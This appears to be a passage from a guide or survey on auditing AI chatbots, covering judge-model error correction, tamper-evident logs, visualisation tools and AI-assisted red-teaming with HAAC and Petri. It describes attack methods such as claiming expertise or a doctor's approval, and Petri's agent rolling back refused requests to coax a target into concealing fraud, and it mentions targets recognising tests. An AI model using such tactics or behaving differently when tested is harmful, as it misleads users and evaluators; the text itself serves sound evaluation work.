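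This is a particular problem for auditors, because alarming prompts are the most likely to trigger a switch to another model. When independent evaluators tested Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

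Refusals can be misjudged even when no substitute model answers in their place. *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, Inspect, warns that a declined request typically scores zero and then looks just like a failure to do the task. In a safety audit, the error can instead favour the model, because a judge may credit it with a sensible refusal when a separate classifier blocked the question.

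### What counts as a failure?

The auditor has defined a failure as the chatbot telling the customer that the combination is safe. On the ninth run, the chatbot replies that ibuprofen is "usually fine for a day or two, but ask your pharmacist", and the auditor has to decide whether this counts as a failure. Either decision makes the definition more precise, so some of the first eight verdicts may now be wrong.

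Researchers who study data labelling call this kind of shift concept evolution, and the "Not Sure" label in AdaTest++ allows for it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports the same shift in people setting up automatic checks and calls it criteria drift.

EvalGen helps developers write checks on a target model's outputs. An assistant model suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several possible checks for each one, some as short programs and others as instructions for a judge model. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of the target's outputs as good or bad. EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those marks and shows the user how well they agree.

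Nine practitioners tried it on a prompt that extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two, for example, began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they required only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant, who had to decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

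Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely settle their criteria before judging outputs, a problem familiar from marking essays. Their study of nine people working on one supplied task is modest evidence for so broad a claim. EvalGen's design may also have made the problem more visible, since users had to finish the whole process and start again to add a criterion.

When a criterion drifts during an audit, the verdicts can improve or become too lenient. Clarifying what "safe" means improves them, but relaxing "all" to "most" because the target keeps failing "all" might just lower the standard to whatever the target can meet. The difference is hard to see afterwards unless the auditor records each version of the criterion and the reason for changing it.

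Drift also makes counts misleading. Suppose the auditor finds eight failures in the first 50 responses, adopts a more lenient standard, and finds four in the next 50. The count fell only because the standard changed, so the auditor has to judge the first 50 again by the new one. One EvalGen participant twice kept to the old standard instead, marking an output as bad to be consistent with earlier marks despite no longer believing that it was.

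During the exploratory stage, an auditor should therefore expect to revise a criterion several times, much as users of Docent refine a rubric while reading transcripts. The auditor then finalizes the wording before the confirmatory runs and applies it to every response.

### Checking the judge model

Auditors can't carefully read ten thousand responses, so they often have a judge model apply the criterion. The judge makes mistakes, so the auditor needs to know its sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity, the share of acceptable responses it doesn't flag.

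To measure a judge's errors, people label a sample of responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the auditor compares their labels with the verdicts. The sample has to include responses that the judge passed, because checking only the flagged ones shows how many flags are wrong but nothing about the failures the judge missed. An assistant that flags possible failures for a human, as one of HAAC's does, needs the same check.

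A check's agreement with the labels must also be measured on labels that weren't used to choose the check. EvalGen tries several checks for each criterion and reports how well the chosen one agrees with the same labels used to choose it. Some participants stopped after labeling 10 outputs. With so few labels, one of several mediocre checks may agree well by luck, as with the questions that failed three times in 10 runs.

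Suppose the auditor has a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which sounds good, and it flags 8% of the chatbot's responses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that two epidemiologists, Rogan and Gladen, published in 1978. They apply it to the share of correct answers, but it works for failures too:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

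= (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85 ≈ 3.5%

The real failure rate is less than half of what the judge reported. Out of 1,000 responses, about 35 are real failures, and the judge flags 32 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 965, or about 48, so six in ten of its 80 flags are false. When failures are rare, even a small error rate on acceptable responses can produce more false flags than there are real failures.

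A judge's errors can also make differences between models look smaller. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge overstates a model's accuracy if the true figure is below 75% and understates it if the true figure is above 75%. On average, a true gap of 10 percentage points between two models would appear as six points.

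The 3.5% is uncertain because the auditor estimated the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels. If those estimates came from 100 real failures and 100 acceptable responses, and the audit covered 1,000 responses, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would run from 0% to about 8%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, since each percentage point changes the number of false flags by nearly ten. Labelling 1,000 acceptable responses instead of 100 would narrow the interval to roughly 1% to 6%. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling a small pilot set, perhaps 10 of each kind, and using the result to decide how to divide the remaining labelling between the two kinds.

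In this case, it would be easier for a person to read all 80 flagged responses. This would confirm about 32 failures. Only the few failures that the judge missed would then need to be estimated. The correction is more useful when there are too many flagged responses to read.

Correction cannot make up for an inaccurate judge. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the correction divides by 0.2 (their sum minus 1), so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when there are few labels. In its tests on biology questions, diagnostic checks could reveal that a comparison was unreliable but could not fully fix it.

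The correction also assumes that the judge is as accurate on the audited responses as on the labelled ones. It still works if failures are more common in one set than the other, but it can be badly wrong if the judge's accuracy was measured on blunt answers about painkillers and the auditor has since moved on to hedged answers about antidepressants. Interactive audits often shift in this way, so each major new topic needs some labels of its own.

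### When the human labels disagree

All of this treats the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree or have a fixed procedure for resolving disagreements. Suppose three pharmacists label 100 of the chatbot's responses. All three fail the same 10 and pass the same 75, but they split on the other 15. The failure rate is 10% if a failure has to be unanimous and 25% if one objection is enough. A majority vote gives a rate between the two. If the auditor reports only that rate, readers can't see how much it depended on the rule.

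The auditor should therefore keep every person's label as well as the final verdict. The 15 split cases may mean that the criterion is unclear, or that the pharmacists disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Rewriting the criterion can fix only the first problem. Individual labels also allow a fairer test of the judge model, because missing a failure that all three pharmacists recognised is a worse mistake than agreeing with one pharmacist against two.

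Shankar and colleagues found two participants who disagreed about hashtags in a way that no single check could have settled. One didn't want the target to extract "Nike" from "#Nike", while the other wanted it extracted without the symbol. EvalGen gave both participants the same program, which checked whether the output contained the symbol. The program matched the second participant's judgements but not the first's, and averaging the two sets of judgements would have described a standard that neither participant held.

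### What the log has to hold

To check the warfarin finding, a second person needs enough detail to send the same question to the same system and judge the answer by the same standard. Inspect is a useful example because it records this kind of detail in a log every time it runs a test. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists what the log contains.

| What a second person needs | What Inspect records |
|---|---|
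| The system | The model requested, the address of the service, the model's settings and any substitute model that answered |
| The test code | The exact revision of the code, whether it had unsaved changes, and the versions of the software packages |
| The exchange | The input, the full conversation, the output, and events such as tool calls, with start and end times |
| The repeats | The number of runs planned for each test item, and which run each response came from |
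| The judgement | The scoring method and its settings, any separate judge model, and the score |
| Changes during the run | The old and new settings, who changed them, when and why |
| Changes afterwards | Edited scores and discarded samples, with the author and the reason |

Programmers usually save their code in numbered revisions, and Inspect records the number of the revision in use. If someone has changed the code since then without saving a new revision, the number no longer identifies what ran, so Inspect also flags the code as "dirty".

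If a reviewer overrules the judge model using Inspect's editing function, the new score takes effect, but the original stays in the log's history with the reviewer's name and reason, so others can see the disagreement. UK AISI's *Log Files* gives the example of correcting a score because the grader had a bug.

By default, Inspect saves space by storing the raw messages it exchanges with the provider only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that end in an error. The rest of the log contains the conversation in Inspect's own format, which is enough for most purposes. An auditor who expects the provider to dispute the finding should turn on full logging before starting, since nobody can recover unsaved raw messages afterwards.

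Inspect can also export the configuration of a finished run so that another person can repeat it with one command. The result may still differ because of random sampling or because the provider has changed the model. If the first person got three failures in 20 and the second gets one in 20, chance could easily explain the difference, but if the second gets none in 200, something has probably changed.

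The log of an interactive audit should include details that a one-off test does not need: whether a person or an assistant model wrote each prompt, which version of the criterion applied, and whether a run was exploratory or confirmatory. It should also include the prompts that the auditor tried and abandoned, because they make up the rest of the 200 prompts. Inspect has free-form tags and notes that can hold this information, but someone has to enter it.

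A common format also lets the second person examine the same evidence in different software, which helps if they distrust the auditor's choice of tool. Transluce's documentation, for example, describes how to convert Inspect logs for use in Docent while preserving each sample's messages and scores.

Full logs can contain private information, especially if they come from real customers. To protect it, the example software in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) stores a hash of each request and response from a live system, with at most a short preview. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and almost any change to the text produces a completely different code. Someone who already has a copy of the response can use the hash to confirm that it is genuine. But nobody can read the response from its hash, so an auditor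 who wants others to check a judgement has to keep the full text too.

### What a tamper-evident log can prove

Inspect's edit history includes only changes made through its editing function. Anyone with access to the log file can also load it, change it and save it again without using that function. A tamper-evident log is meant to expose such changes.

The usual way to detect later changes to a record is a hash chain. In the version by Ojewale and colleagues, each entry stores the previous entry's hash, and the program calculates the new entry's hash from its contents and that earlier hash. Suppose entry 41 records the question about warfarin, entry 42 the chatbot's answer and entry 43 the verdict. If somebody later softens the answer in entry 42, its contents no longer match its hash. If they recalculate that hash, it no longer matches the copy in entry 43. A checker can recalculate the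 hashes from the beginning of the chain and report the first entry with a mismatch.

This method takes little computation and reliably detects changes to the log. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) tested a similar chain by altering, reordering, inserting and deleting entries in 2,000 randomised trials. The check caught every change, and adding an entry took tens of microseconds. Nakrani acknowledges that this perfect score is expected, because it follows from how a hash chain works.

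A plain hash chain can miss two kinds of tampering. Someone who controls the whole file can change an entry and recalculate every hash after it, which produces a new chain with no errors. They can also delete entries from the end, and all the remaining links will still match. Replaying the chain therefore can't confirm that nobody has cut the log short, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it does.

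To catch either, a checker needs a record of the chain's length and latest hash, kept where the forger can't reach it. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that stores both in a separate file on the same machine, and presents this as an aid to integrity, not an independent guarantee. An auditor gets much better protection by sending the latest hash to an outside timestamping service, or by emailing it to the company under audit at the end of each day. The recipient can't learn the findings from the hash, and the auditor can't afterwards rewrite the earlier entries without being caught.

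The chain protects whatever the auditor's software wrote down, including false entries such as a wrong model name. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes to partly solve this problem by running the model inside a protected area of the processor, which can sign a statement of what it loaded. An outsider could then verify that the approved model, prompt and scoring rubric were used and that nobody had changed the output. For a commercial chatbot, only the provider could set this up.

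A valid chain doesn't show that the log is complete. An auditor could run 200 questions on one computer, copy the two worst into a chained log on another, and hand over a record that passes every check. The tool can help by saving each request before the response arrives, so that the auditor can't decide what to keep after seeing the answer. The provider's usage records could also show, for example, that the auditor sent 2,000 requests and logged 20.

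Ojewale and colleagues point out that a log can establish the order of events but not their causes. Suppose the pharmacy changed the chatbot's system prompt on Monday and the first dangerous answer appeared on Tuesday. A sound log can prove both dates, but to find out whether the new prompt caused the answer, someone has to rerun the question with both the old and new prompts, perhaps 40 times each.

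## What does visualisation help an auditor see?

An auditor who has logged 2,000 responses from the pharmacy's chatbot can check any one of them, but a list that long doesn't show which topics the auditor has neglected or where most of the failures are. A good display shows both at once. Displays can also mislead, because somebody has to choose what to count, how to group it and what to leave out.

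### What the audit has covered

The simplest coverage display is a grid. In this invented example, each cell gives the number of dangerous answers and the number of runs.

| Medicine | Customer asks directly | Customer describes a symptom first | Customer claims a doctor approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkillers | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Antidepressants | 0 of 20 | 0 of 2 | No runs |
| Herbal remedies | 0 of 1 | No runs | No runs |

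If the tool coloured the cells by number of failures, seven of the nine would look equally safe. Only two of those seven contain 20 or more runs, and three contain none. The tool should show the number of runs and give untested cells their own colour. Even then, the grid has no row for a medicine that nobody thought of. The topic tree in AdaTest++ has the same limitation.

*Vipera*, the tool for auditing image generators, avoids this problem by taking its categories from the target's output. If the auditor requests images of a doctor, for example, Vipera picks four at random and has an assistant model describe the contents of each as a tree, with "foreground" and "background" as the main branches. It then merges the four trees and keeps at most five of the items at the ends of the branches, chosen at random so that rare items are as likely to appear as common ones. The auditor can add to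 the resulting diagram, called a scene graph.

In an early trial, five auditors described the graph as a checklist that drew their attention to things they would have overlooked. Three found it too dense to go through, so the later version is small. But a small graph misses a lot. If an object appears in only one of 30 images, there is a 13% chance that the sample of four images will include it, and even then Vipera may drop it.

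Text has no foreground or background, so a version of Vipera for chatbots would need a different tree, perhaps of topics and kinds of advice. Taking categories from a sample of responses could still work, but Vipera's user study covered only images, so it can't confirm this.

In that study, 20 students and four experts audited Stable Diffusion XL. Each participant used three versions of the tool for 15 minutes each, starting with a basic version and finishing with the full one. In between, half used a version that added only the scene graph, and half used one that added only AI suggestions (new prompts and criteria proposed by an assistant model). Participants rated their own performance and several kinds of workload. The *p*-values below are adjusted for the number of comparisons, and lower values are stronger evidence of a real difference.

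| Comparison | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Full version against basic | Better self-rated performance | 0.040 |
| Full version against basic | Lower mental demand | 0.051 |
| AI suggestions only against basic | Lower mental demand | 0.002 |
| Scene graph only against basic | Better self-rated performance | 0.070 |

The figures match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. A two-sided test would roughly double them. The effect of the AI suggestions on mental demand would still be significant at the usual 0.05 level, but the full version's effect on performance would not.

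The scene graph may also have added time pressure. Participants said they spent a long time looking for promising criteria when it was on the screen, and two felt pressured by its structure. The evidence for this is their own accounts and trends that were not statistically significant. Others liked the graph because it made them look at parts of an image they would normally have ignored.

Participants used more criteria with the scene graph, the suggestions or both than with the basic version. But they saved fewer charts and images as evidence with the full version (0.8 per prompt) than with the basic one (1.2). They may have explored more and documented less. The fixed order of the sessions may also explain the drop, since by the third session they had already found the most obvious problems. Either way, an audit that covers more criteria doesn't necessarily produce more findings.

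The assistant model wrote 78% of the criteria in the full version, so the audit's coverage depended heavily on its suggestions. Several participants complained that these became repetitive or uninteresting after a while.

### Comparing groups and models

To compare groups in Vipera, the auditor adds an attribute, such as gender, to an object in the scene graph, such as a doctor. A judge model labels every image, and Vipera draws the totals as stacked bars inside the graph, with a colour for each prompt. If the auditor accepts a suggestion to replace "doctor" with "nurse", Vipera copies the attributes to a new branch. The auditor can point to any bar to highlight the images it counts.

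A bar chart of raw counts can mislead when the groups differ in size. If all 15 doctors and 12 of 30 nurses are men, the two "male" bars will be similar in length, although men make up 100% of the doctors and 40% of the nurses.

This part of Vipera would work for chatbots with little change. A judge model could label whether each response refers the customer to a pharmacist, and the auditor could compare how often this happens for customers who write in fluent English and for those who don't. The same chart could compare two models that received the same prompts, although Vipera would need further work to audit several models at once.

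A chart looks equally precise whether or not the labels behind it are right. Many participants in the Vipera study noticed wrong labels, but only about half of them tried to correct the errors, and many ended up trusting the wrong results. Auditors of text would probably catch fewer mistakes, because they would have to read the response, whereas these participants could see at a glance that a label didn't fit a picture.

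### Tracing how a failure developed

A chart of totals doesn't show when or how a target started to fail. *AdversaFlow* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a display that follows a target through repeated rounds of attack and retraining. In each round, an attacker model writes hostile prompts, the target responds and another model scores the responses. The system then trains both the attacker and the target on the results.

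The user can view the process at three levels of detail. The top level is an area chart covering all the rounds, with a coloured band for each of six levels of harm, from 0 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. The width of each band shows the number of responses. Zooming in shows each round as a Sankey diagram, in which bands connect types of request, such as requests for misinformation, to the level of harm in the responses. Clicking on a band opens a line chart of how its size changed over time.

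AdversaFlow also tests every version of the target on the same validation prompts, so it can draw the path of a single prompt from round to round. It ranks these prompts by fluctuation, which is the sum of all the changes in harm level:

*F* = |*l*₂ − *l*₁| + |*l*₃ − *l*₂| + … + |*l*ₙ − *l*ₙ₋₁|

Here *l*₁ is the level in the first round and *l*ₙ the level in the latest. A prompt with levels of 0, 5, 0 and 5 scores 15, while one with 0, 0, 5 and 5 scores 5. The ranking therefore puts the target's least stable behaviour first. A prompt that gets full compliance every time scores 0 and comes last, so an auditor who read only the top of the list could miss the target's worst behaviour.

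Two security researchers tried the system. One saw that the most harmful responses became much rarer after the 12th of 20 rounds. He zoomed in and concluded that training had concentrated on requests for help with malicious acts, so he increased the share of requests that might expose private information.

Deng and colleagues then tested the target on 384 separate prompts. The attack success rate was 87.2% before this training. After 25 rounds, it was 48.4% without the researcher's change and 44.3% with it. That difference is about 16 prompts, in a single training run guided by one person. His diagnosis is also a doubtful explanation for the difference, because the test included only three prompts about exposing information, and the target failed on two of them both with and without the change. Most of the improvement was on prompts about discrimination and offensive language.

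AdversaFlow tracks one prompt across successive versions of a model, but an auditor of a chatbot often needs to follow a conversation from turn to turn. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't analyse attacks that depend on a long context. An auditor could still adapt its path display to plot the harm level that a judge model assigns to each turn.

Suppose the four responses in a conversation about warfarin score 0, 0, 1 and 4. The auditor should start reading at the fourth response, but the cause of its score may lie earlier, perhaps in the second turn, where the customer claims to be a nurse. The auditor can test this by rerunning the conversation several times with and without that claim. With thousands of conversations, the auditor would need to cluster the transcripts before choosing which to plot.

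### Maps of prompts

AdversaFlow also shows each prompt as a dot on a map. An embedding model converts the prompt into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. A method called t-SNE then reduces each list to two coordinates, mostly keeping close neighbours together. The user can draw a loop around a group of dots to have the system use more prompts like the ones inside it.

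Auditors can easily read too much into such a map. The axes have no meaning, the distance between two far-apart groups is unreliable, and t-SNE can produce apparent clusters from data that has none. A blank area may represent a kind of prompt nobody has tried, or just a gap that t-SNE left when it flattened the data.

One of the researchers using AdversaFlow observed that the target model handled prompts near the centre of the map well and was vulnerable to those further out. The other noticed that most of the prompts it still handled badly were at the lower left, and selected that area for more training. The second researcher's use of the map is easier to defend, because prompts that are close together probably have something in common, while being near the centre may just be an accident of the layout. Deng and colleagues did not check whether either pattern would appear in a different layout.

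An auditor who sees a cluster of failures should read a sample of the prompts and describe what they share. The auditor can then test that description without relying on the map by writing new prompts that fit it. If the description is right, these should fail more often than other prompts.

### Looking inside one response

When the pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer that two drugs are safe together, the auditor may want to know how close the chatbot came to giving a warning. *generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024) displays the alternative responses as a tree. Each node is a word or part of a word, and the thickness of the line leading to it shows its probability.

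The tree comes from a procedure called beam search, which extends several possible responses at once and keeps only the few most likely at each step. Suppose it keeps two, and the response so far is "Taking them together is". The most likely next words, with invented probabilities, are "not" (0.5), "usually" (0.4) and "fine" (0.1). The search drops "fine" and then considers the next word for each of the two responses it kept.

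| Continuation | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "usually fine" | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| "not safe" | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.30 |
| "not recommended" | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| "usually avoided" | 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.04 |

The search keeps the first two, and the tree marks "usually fine" as the most likely response. It also shows the auditor that a warning was almost as likely, which the finished response would not have shown. But the tree leaves out the other two warnings, and a chatbot that picks words at random according to these probabilities would give a warning 54% of the time. The tree is therefore useful for forming hypotheses, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the chatbot fails.

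Users can also put a placeholder in a prompt and compare the trees for different names. With GPT-2, an old and fairly weak model, "After receiving their degree, John wants to become" continued with "a lawyer", while the same prompt about Jessica continued with "a nurse". Two names are too few to show that gender caused the difference. Seeing the whole sentence also helps the auditor avoid mistakes that come from counting words. When Spinner and colleagues added "However" to another prompt, the model often wrote that the person was *not* a player of some sport, and a word count would have recorded "player" as a match.

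Four computational linguists tried this mode on two small models, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each of two tasks, one about negation and one about bias. All found it intuitive, and three used the placeholder intensively. They rarely or never used the word lists or the chart of overlaps between trees. One warned that the tree misleads when many words are about equally likely, because it leaves out some that are nearly as probable as those it shows. Six non-experts also liked generAItor, but they used it to write an article, so their approval is little evidence of its value for auditing. Neither group's results show whether the tree helps people find more failures.

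To draw the tree, generAItor needs the probabilities of the target's next words, which an auditor using a public chat window can't get.

A salience display instead highlights the parts of the prompt that appear to have influenced the response. Google's *Prompt debugging with LIT* presents the Learning Interpretability Tool, formerly the Language Interpretability Tool, as a debugger for prompts, with a prompt editor at the top of the screen and salience results at the bottom.

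One way to calculate salience is integrated gradients, which Beekman (2026) describes in *Diagnosing Failure Patterns in Large Language Models*. The method starts from a neutral baseline, such as a blank prompt, and gradually changes it into the real prompt, which is possible because the model represents words as numbers. Along the way, it adds up how sensitive the response is to each word.

Suppose a customer writes that a doctor approved the combination, and the display gives "doctor" and "approved" equal scores of 0.5. The table shows two simple targets that would both produce these scores. The variables *x*₁ and *x*₂ measure how fully each word is present, from 0 to 1, and each formula gives the strength of the reassurance.

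| What triggers the reassurance | Formula | Salience of each word | Strength after deleting one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words together | *x*₁ × *x*₂ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either word alone | The smaller of 1 and *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 0.5 | 1 |

The salience display is identical for the two targets, but deleting a word reveals a difference between them. Beekman therefore treats salience scores as clues to investigate, not as causal explanations. In an audit, the prompt editor is more important than the salience display. The auditor can use the highlighted words to decide what to edit, then replace "doctor" with "neighbour", for example, and run both versions several times. Replacing a word is usually better than deleting it, because a deletion can leave an odd sentence, and the oddness itself can change the response.

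### How practitioners use the displays

Google recommends LIT's visual format as a way to involve policy and legal staff in testing models. Beekman's study for his master's thesis at TU Delft suggests that these staff would need a lot of help. He built a toolkit that combines standard tests, quality scores, salience displays and side-by-side comparisons of runs, and watched eight people with machine learning experience use it for about half an hour each. Four examined a model that summarises academic papers, and four examined one that simplifies them.

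Seven of the eight began with a baseline run to see how the model normally behaved before trying anything more specialised. All eight cross-checked several signals before drawing conclusions. One, for example, went back to an individual output to find out why its factual-consistency score was low. Six described comparing runs to see whether a new prompt or setting had made a difference.

Every participant came across an unfamiliar method or score, and six needed outside help to continue, such as asking a chatbot or looking up a definition. Even with a definition, participants often didn't know what to do about the result. One said they wouldn't know how to spot a good improvement. Another didn't understand why the toolkit had two categories of test and "just clicked random stuff" when setting it up.

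Some of this confusion would probably fade with practice, because Beekman deliberately gave no tutorial beyond an optional video. He also designed the toolkit and analysed the sessions himself. The participants came through his supervisors' professional contacts, and they were looking for poor summaries and simplifications, not dangerous behaviour. Even so, if machine-learning engineers and researchers struggle to interpret these results, a lawyer is unlikely to find them easier.

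The toolkit also made it hard to act on what the displays showed. One participant looking at individual outputs wanted to change the prompt and rerun only a sample that had gone badly, but the toolkit could only rerun the whole set. An auditor following up a suspicious response has to make such small changes repeatedly, so the display needs to let them edit the prompt and rerun only that sample.

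## How much of an audit can be handed to AI?

Auditors can use AI for one small task, such as suggesting the next probe, or they can have an agent run the whole conversation and then read the transcript themselves. Their findings depend on how the target model behaves, but the more work they hand over, the more the findings also depend on the AI's choices and mistakes.

### From WeAudit to HAAC

In the *WeAudit* workflow (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), auditors get help from other people instead of from AI. Users compare images from different prompts side by side, look at what others have tried, decide whether an image is harmful and write a structured report. Other users can then discuss the report and try to verify the finding.

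WeAudit's design came partly from watching 11 people test an image generator. One of them entered "An African man and his car", suspected a bias in the objects that appeared beside people, and reran the prompt with "in the U.S." and "in Africa" added. Participants found more to comment on when their prompts involved places or jobs they knew, but most drew on their own experience only when the researchers told them to. Deng and colleagues later had 45 people use WeAudit for three weeks and showed the results to 10 practitioners, who could imagine using such reports in their own evaluations.

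HAAC adds AI to this workflow. In 15 sessions with three practitioners who had audited AI systems for online shopping, Park and colleagues worked out how to divide the work between people and AI. They call an activity automated if an AI does it without anyone reviewing each output, augmented if an AI proposes and a person decides, and reserved if a person does it without AI.

| Activity | How HAAC divides the work | Level |
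|---|---|---|
| Explore | The Scenario Generator suggests probes, and the auditor uses, edits or ignores them | Augmented |
| Inspect | The auditor reads the response and decides whether to continue | Reserved |
| Reflect | The Detector flags possible failures, and the auditor confirms or dismisses them | Augmented |
| Report | The Report Generator writes a draft, and the auditor edits and submits it | Augmented |
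| Synthesise | The Synthesizer groups the reports from many sessions | Automated |
| Review | Practitioners decide which findings matter | Reserved |

The last two activities replace WeAudit's discussion and verification. As a result, no second auditor checks a report before it reaches the practitioners.

The auditor describes a shopper and a product and chooses which types of failure to look for. The Scenario Generator then suggests three messages, each with its strategy and a short reason. One example asks which supplements a mother who can't afford her medication could take for her blood sugar. Park and colleagues warn about shared blind spots, but in the version they tested, the assistants and the target all ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which offers little protection against them.

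### What 71 students did with the help

Park and colleagues asked 71 students in one university course to find failures in a shopping assistant. Each student worked for 12 minutes without AI and 12 minutes with HAAC, and about half started with HAAC. Most of the students had never done red teaming.

The average attack success rate was 4.0% without AI and 14.2% with it. Thirty students did better with HAAC and six did worse. The other 35, almost half the group, had no successful attacks either way.

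With HAAC, each student also used more attack strategies on average (3.3 instead of 2.5) and asked about more types of product (3.1 instead of 2.5). The number of failure types students looked for barely changed.

As a group, though, the students had already tried every strategy without AI. HAAC increased the median number of students who tried each strategy from 10 to 21.5. For example, only two students working without AI claimed professional expertise to get round a restriction. The suggestions might therefore add little coverage for an organisation with 71 auditors, but a lot for one with two or three.

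The Scenario Generator's suggestions were most useful to students who had no ideas of their own. Twenty-four students said the tool led them to attacks they might not have thought of. But six said it narrowed their search, including one who noticed that their prompts had started to follow the AI's style.

### What counted as a success

Another model, GPT-5.2, read each student's notes and final report and recorded whether the student thought the attack on the shopping assistant had worked. Its instructions were to count ambiguous notes as a success. Nobody independent judged the assistant's answers, and the results are hard to reconcile with the study's other records.

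| | Without AI | With HAAC |
|---|---|---|
| Probes the students sent | 248 | 310 |
| Detector flagged a failure | No Detector | 275 (89%) |
| Student rated the severity High or Critical | 35 (14%) | 133 (43%) |
| GPT-5.2 counted a success | 11 (4%) | 51 (16%) |

Students recorded the same type of failure as the Detector on 264 of the 275 flagged turns, but at least 213 of those turns did not count as successes. At least 82 of the turns that students rated High or Critical also did not count as successes.

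Students may have left the Detector's labels in place without agreeing with them. That can't fully explain the pattern, because at least 24 turns without AI also had a High or Critical rating and no success. Perhaps some students rated how dangerous the request was, even when the assistant handled it well. Also, only 160 reports with AI drafts existed for the 310 probes, so GPT-5.2 may sometimes have had little to read.

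The drafts make the low count more puzzling. Students submitted 150 of the 160 unchanged, so GPT-5.2 was often looking for a student's opinion in text written by another AI. The Report Generator based the drafts on the Detector's verdicts, most of which were "failure", so GPT-5.2 should have found far more than 51 successes. Park and colleagues do not explain why it didn't.

The attack success rate can't show how often the shopping assistant failed in the HAAC sessions, because different rows of the table give failure rates of 16%, 43% and 89% of probes.

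Another problem with comparing the two conditions is that students using HAAC saw the Detector's verdict before they finished their own. This may have helped them notice real failures they would have missed, or led them to count harmless answers as failures. Either would raise the success rate even if the probes were no better.

The results for probes that students wrote themselves fit this explanation. These probes succeeded 4.4% of the time when students worked without AI and 12.9% of the time when they used HAAC. Park and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's suggestions may have taught students to write better attacks. But the students who used HAAC also had the Detector, so the study can't separate the two effects.

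In the HAAC sessions, the AI's probes and the students' own both went through the Detector, so comparing them is fairer. The AI's probes succeeded 19.1% of the time and the students' 12.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students also chose when to use the AI's suggestions, and may have done so more often when they were stuck.

The study therefore shows that students with AI recorded more failures, but not that they caused more. To find out, experts would have to judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI, as Park and colleagues recommend.

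### When reviewing becomes accepting

Careful reviewers would probably have disagreed with the Detector more often than the students did. It found a failure on nearly nine turns in ten, and some students complained that it flagged harmless answers. A high rate of agreement with an AI isn't necessarily over-reliance on its own, since the AI may be right.

Students also seem to have thought less about their reports when the AI was helping, and one admitted to not spending much time thinking. The median report was still longer with AI, at 52 words instead of 16, so a practitioner might assume that the student had examined the response more closely.

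Park and colleagues distinguish between AI that gives people something to reason about and AI that does the reasoning for them. When AI suggests a probe, the auditor still has to send it, read the answer and decide what it means. The Detector and the Report Generator instead present a finished conclusion, which is easier to accept than to check. Participants in the *Vipera* study similarly noticed wrong labels but did not correct them.

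A simple remedy would be to have auditors record their own verdict before they see the Detector's. HAAC's dashboard already shows both judgements when they differ, but practitioners learn little from a disagreement if the auditor has usually copied the AI. The practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed in a second study also wanted to evaluate the auditing agents.

### How Petri runs a conversation

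In Petri, an auditor agent conducts the entire conversation with the target model. Someone could use it, for example, to test whether the target will help hide a fraud.

1. The person writes a seed instruction, such as "Find out whether the target will help a manager conceal accounting fraud". Petri 2.0 came with 181 ready-made seeds.
2. The agent invents a setting. It writes a system prompt that makes the target a finance assistant at a made-up company and describes the tools available, such as one for searching the accounts.
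3. The agent plays every other part. It writes the manager's messages and, when the target searches the accounts, makes up the entries that the search returns.
4. If the target refuses to help, the agent can roll the conversation back and try another approach, perhaps asking the target to "tidy up" the entries. Each attempt becomes a separate branch of the transcript.
5. A judge model reads the transcript and gives scores from 1 to 10 for several qualities, including how concerning the target's behaviour was and whether it showed signs of recognising a test.
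6. A person reads the transcripts, starting with those that scored highest, and decides whether the target really did anything wrong.

The last step matters because the judge can be wrong. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) labelled 65 transcripts by hand to compare several ways of judging whether the target had recognised a test. A judge agreed more closely with the human labels when it scored one quality at a time than when it scored them all together, which is the default for Petri's judge. The researchers did not check the other scores against human labels.

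The experiments used Petri 2.0. In Petri 3, the current release, other software can revise the agent's next action before the target sees it.

Rollback makes Petri better at finding failures but makes it harder to measure how common they are. In one experiment, Ahlqvist and colleagues let the agent continue for 235 turns instead of 30, which typically produced five to nine branches. The most concerning branch scored higher than an ordinary audit with no rollback. But reporting the worst of nine branches as the target's usual behaviour would be the same mistake as picking the questions that happened to fail three times in ten runs.

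### Can an agent find a hidden behaviour?

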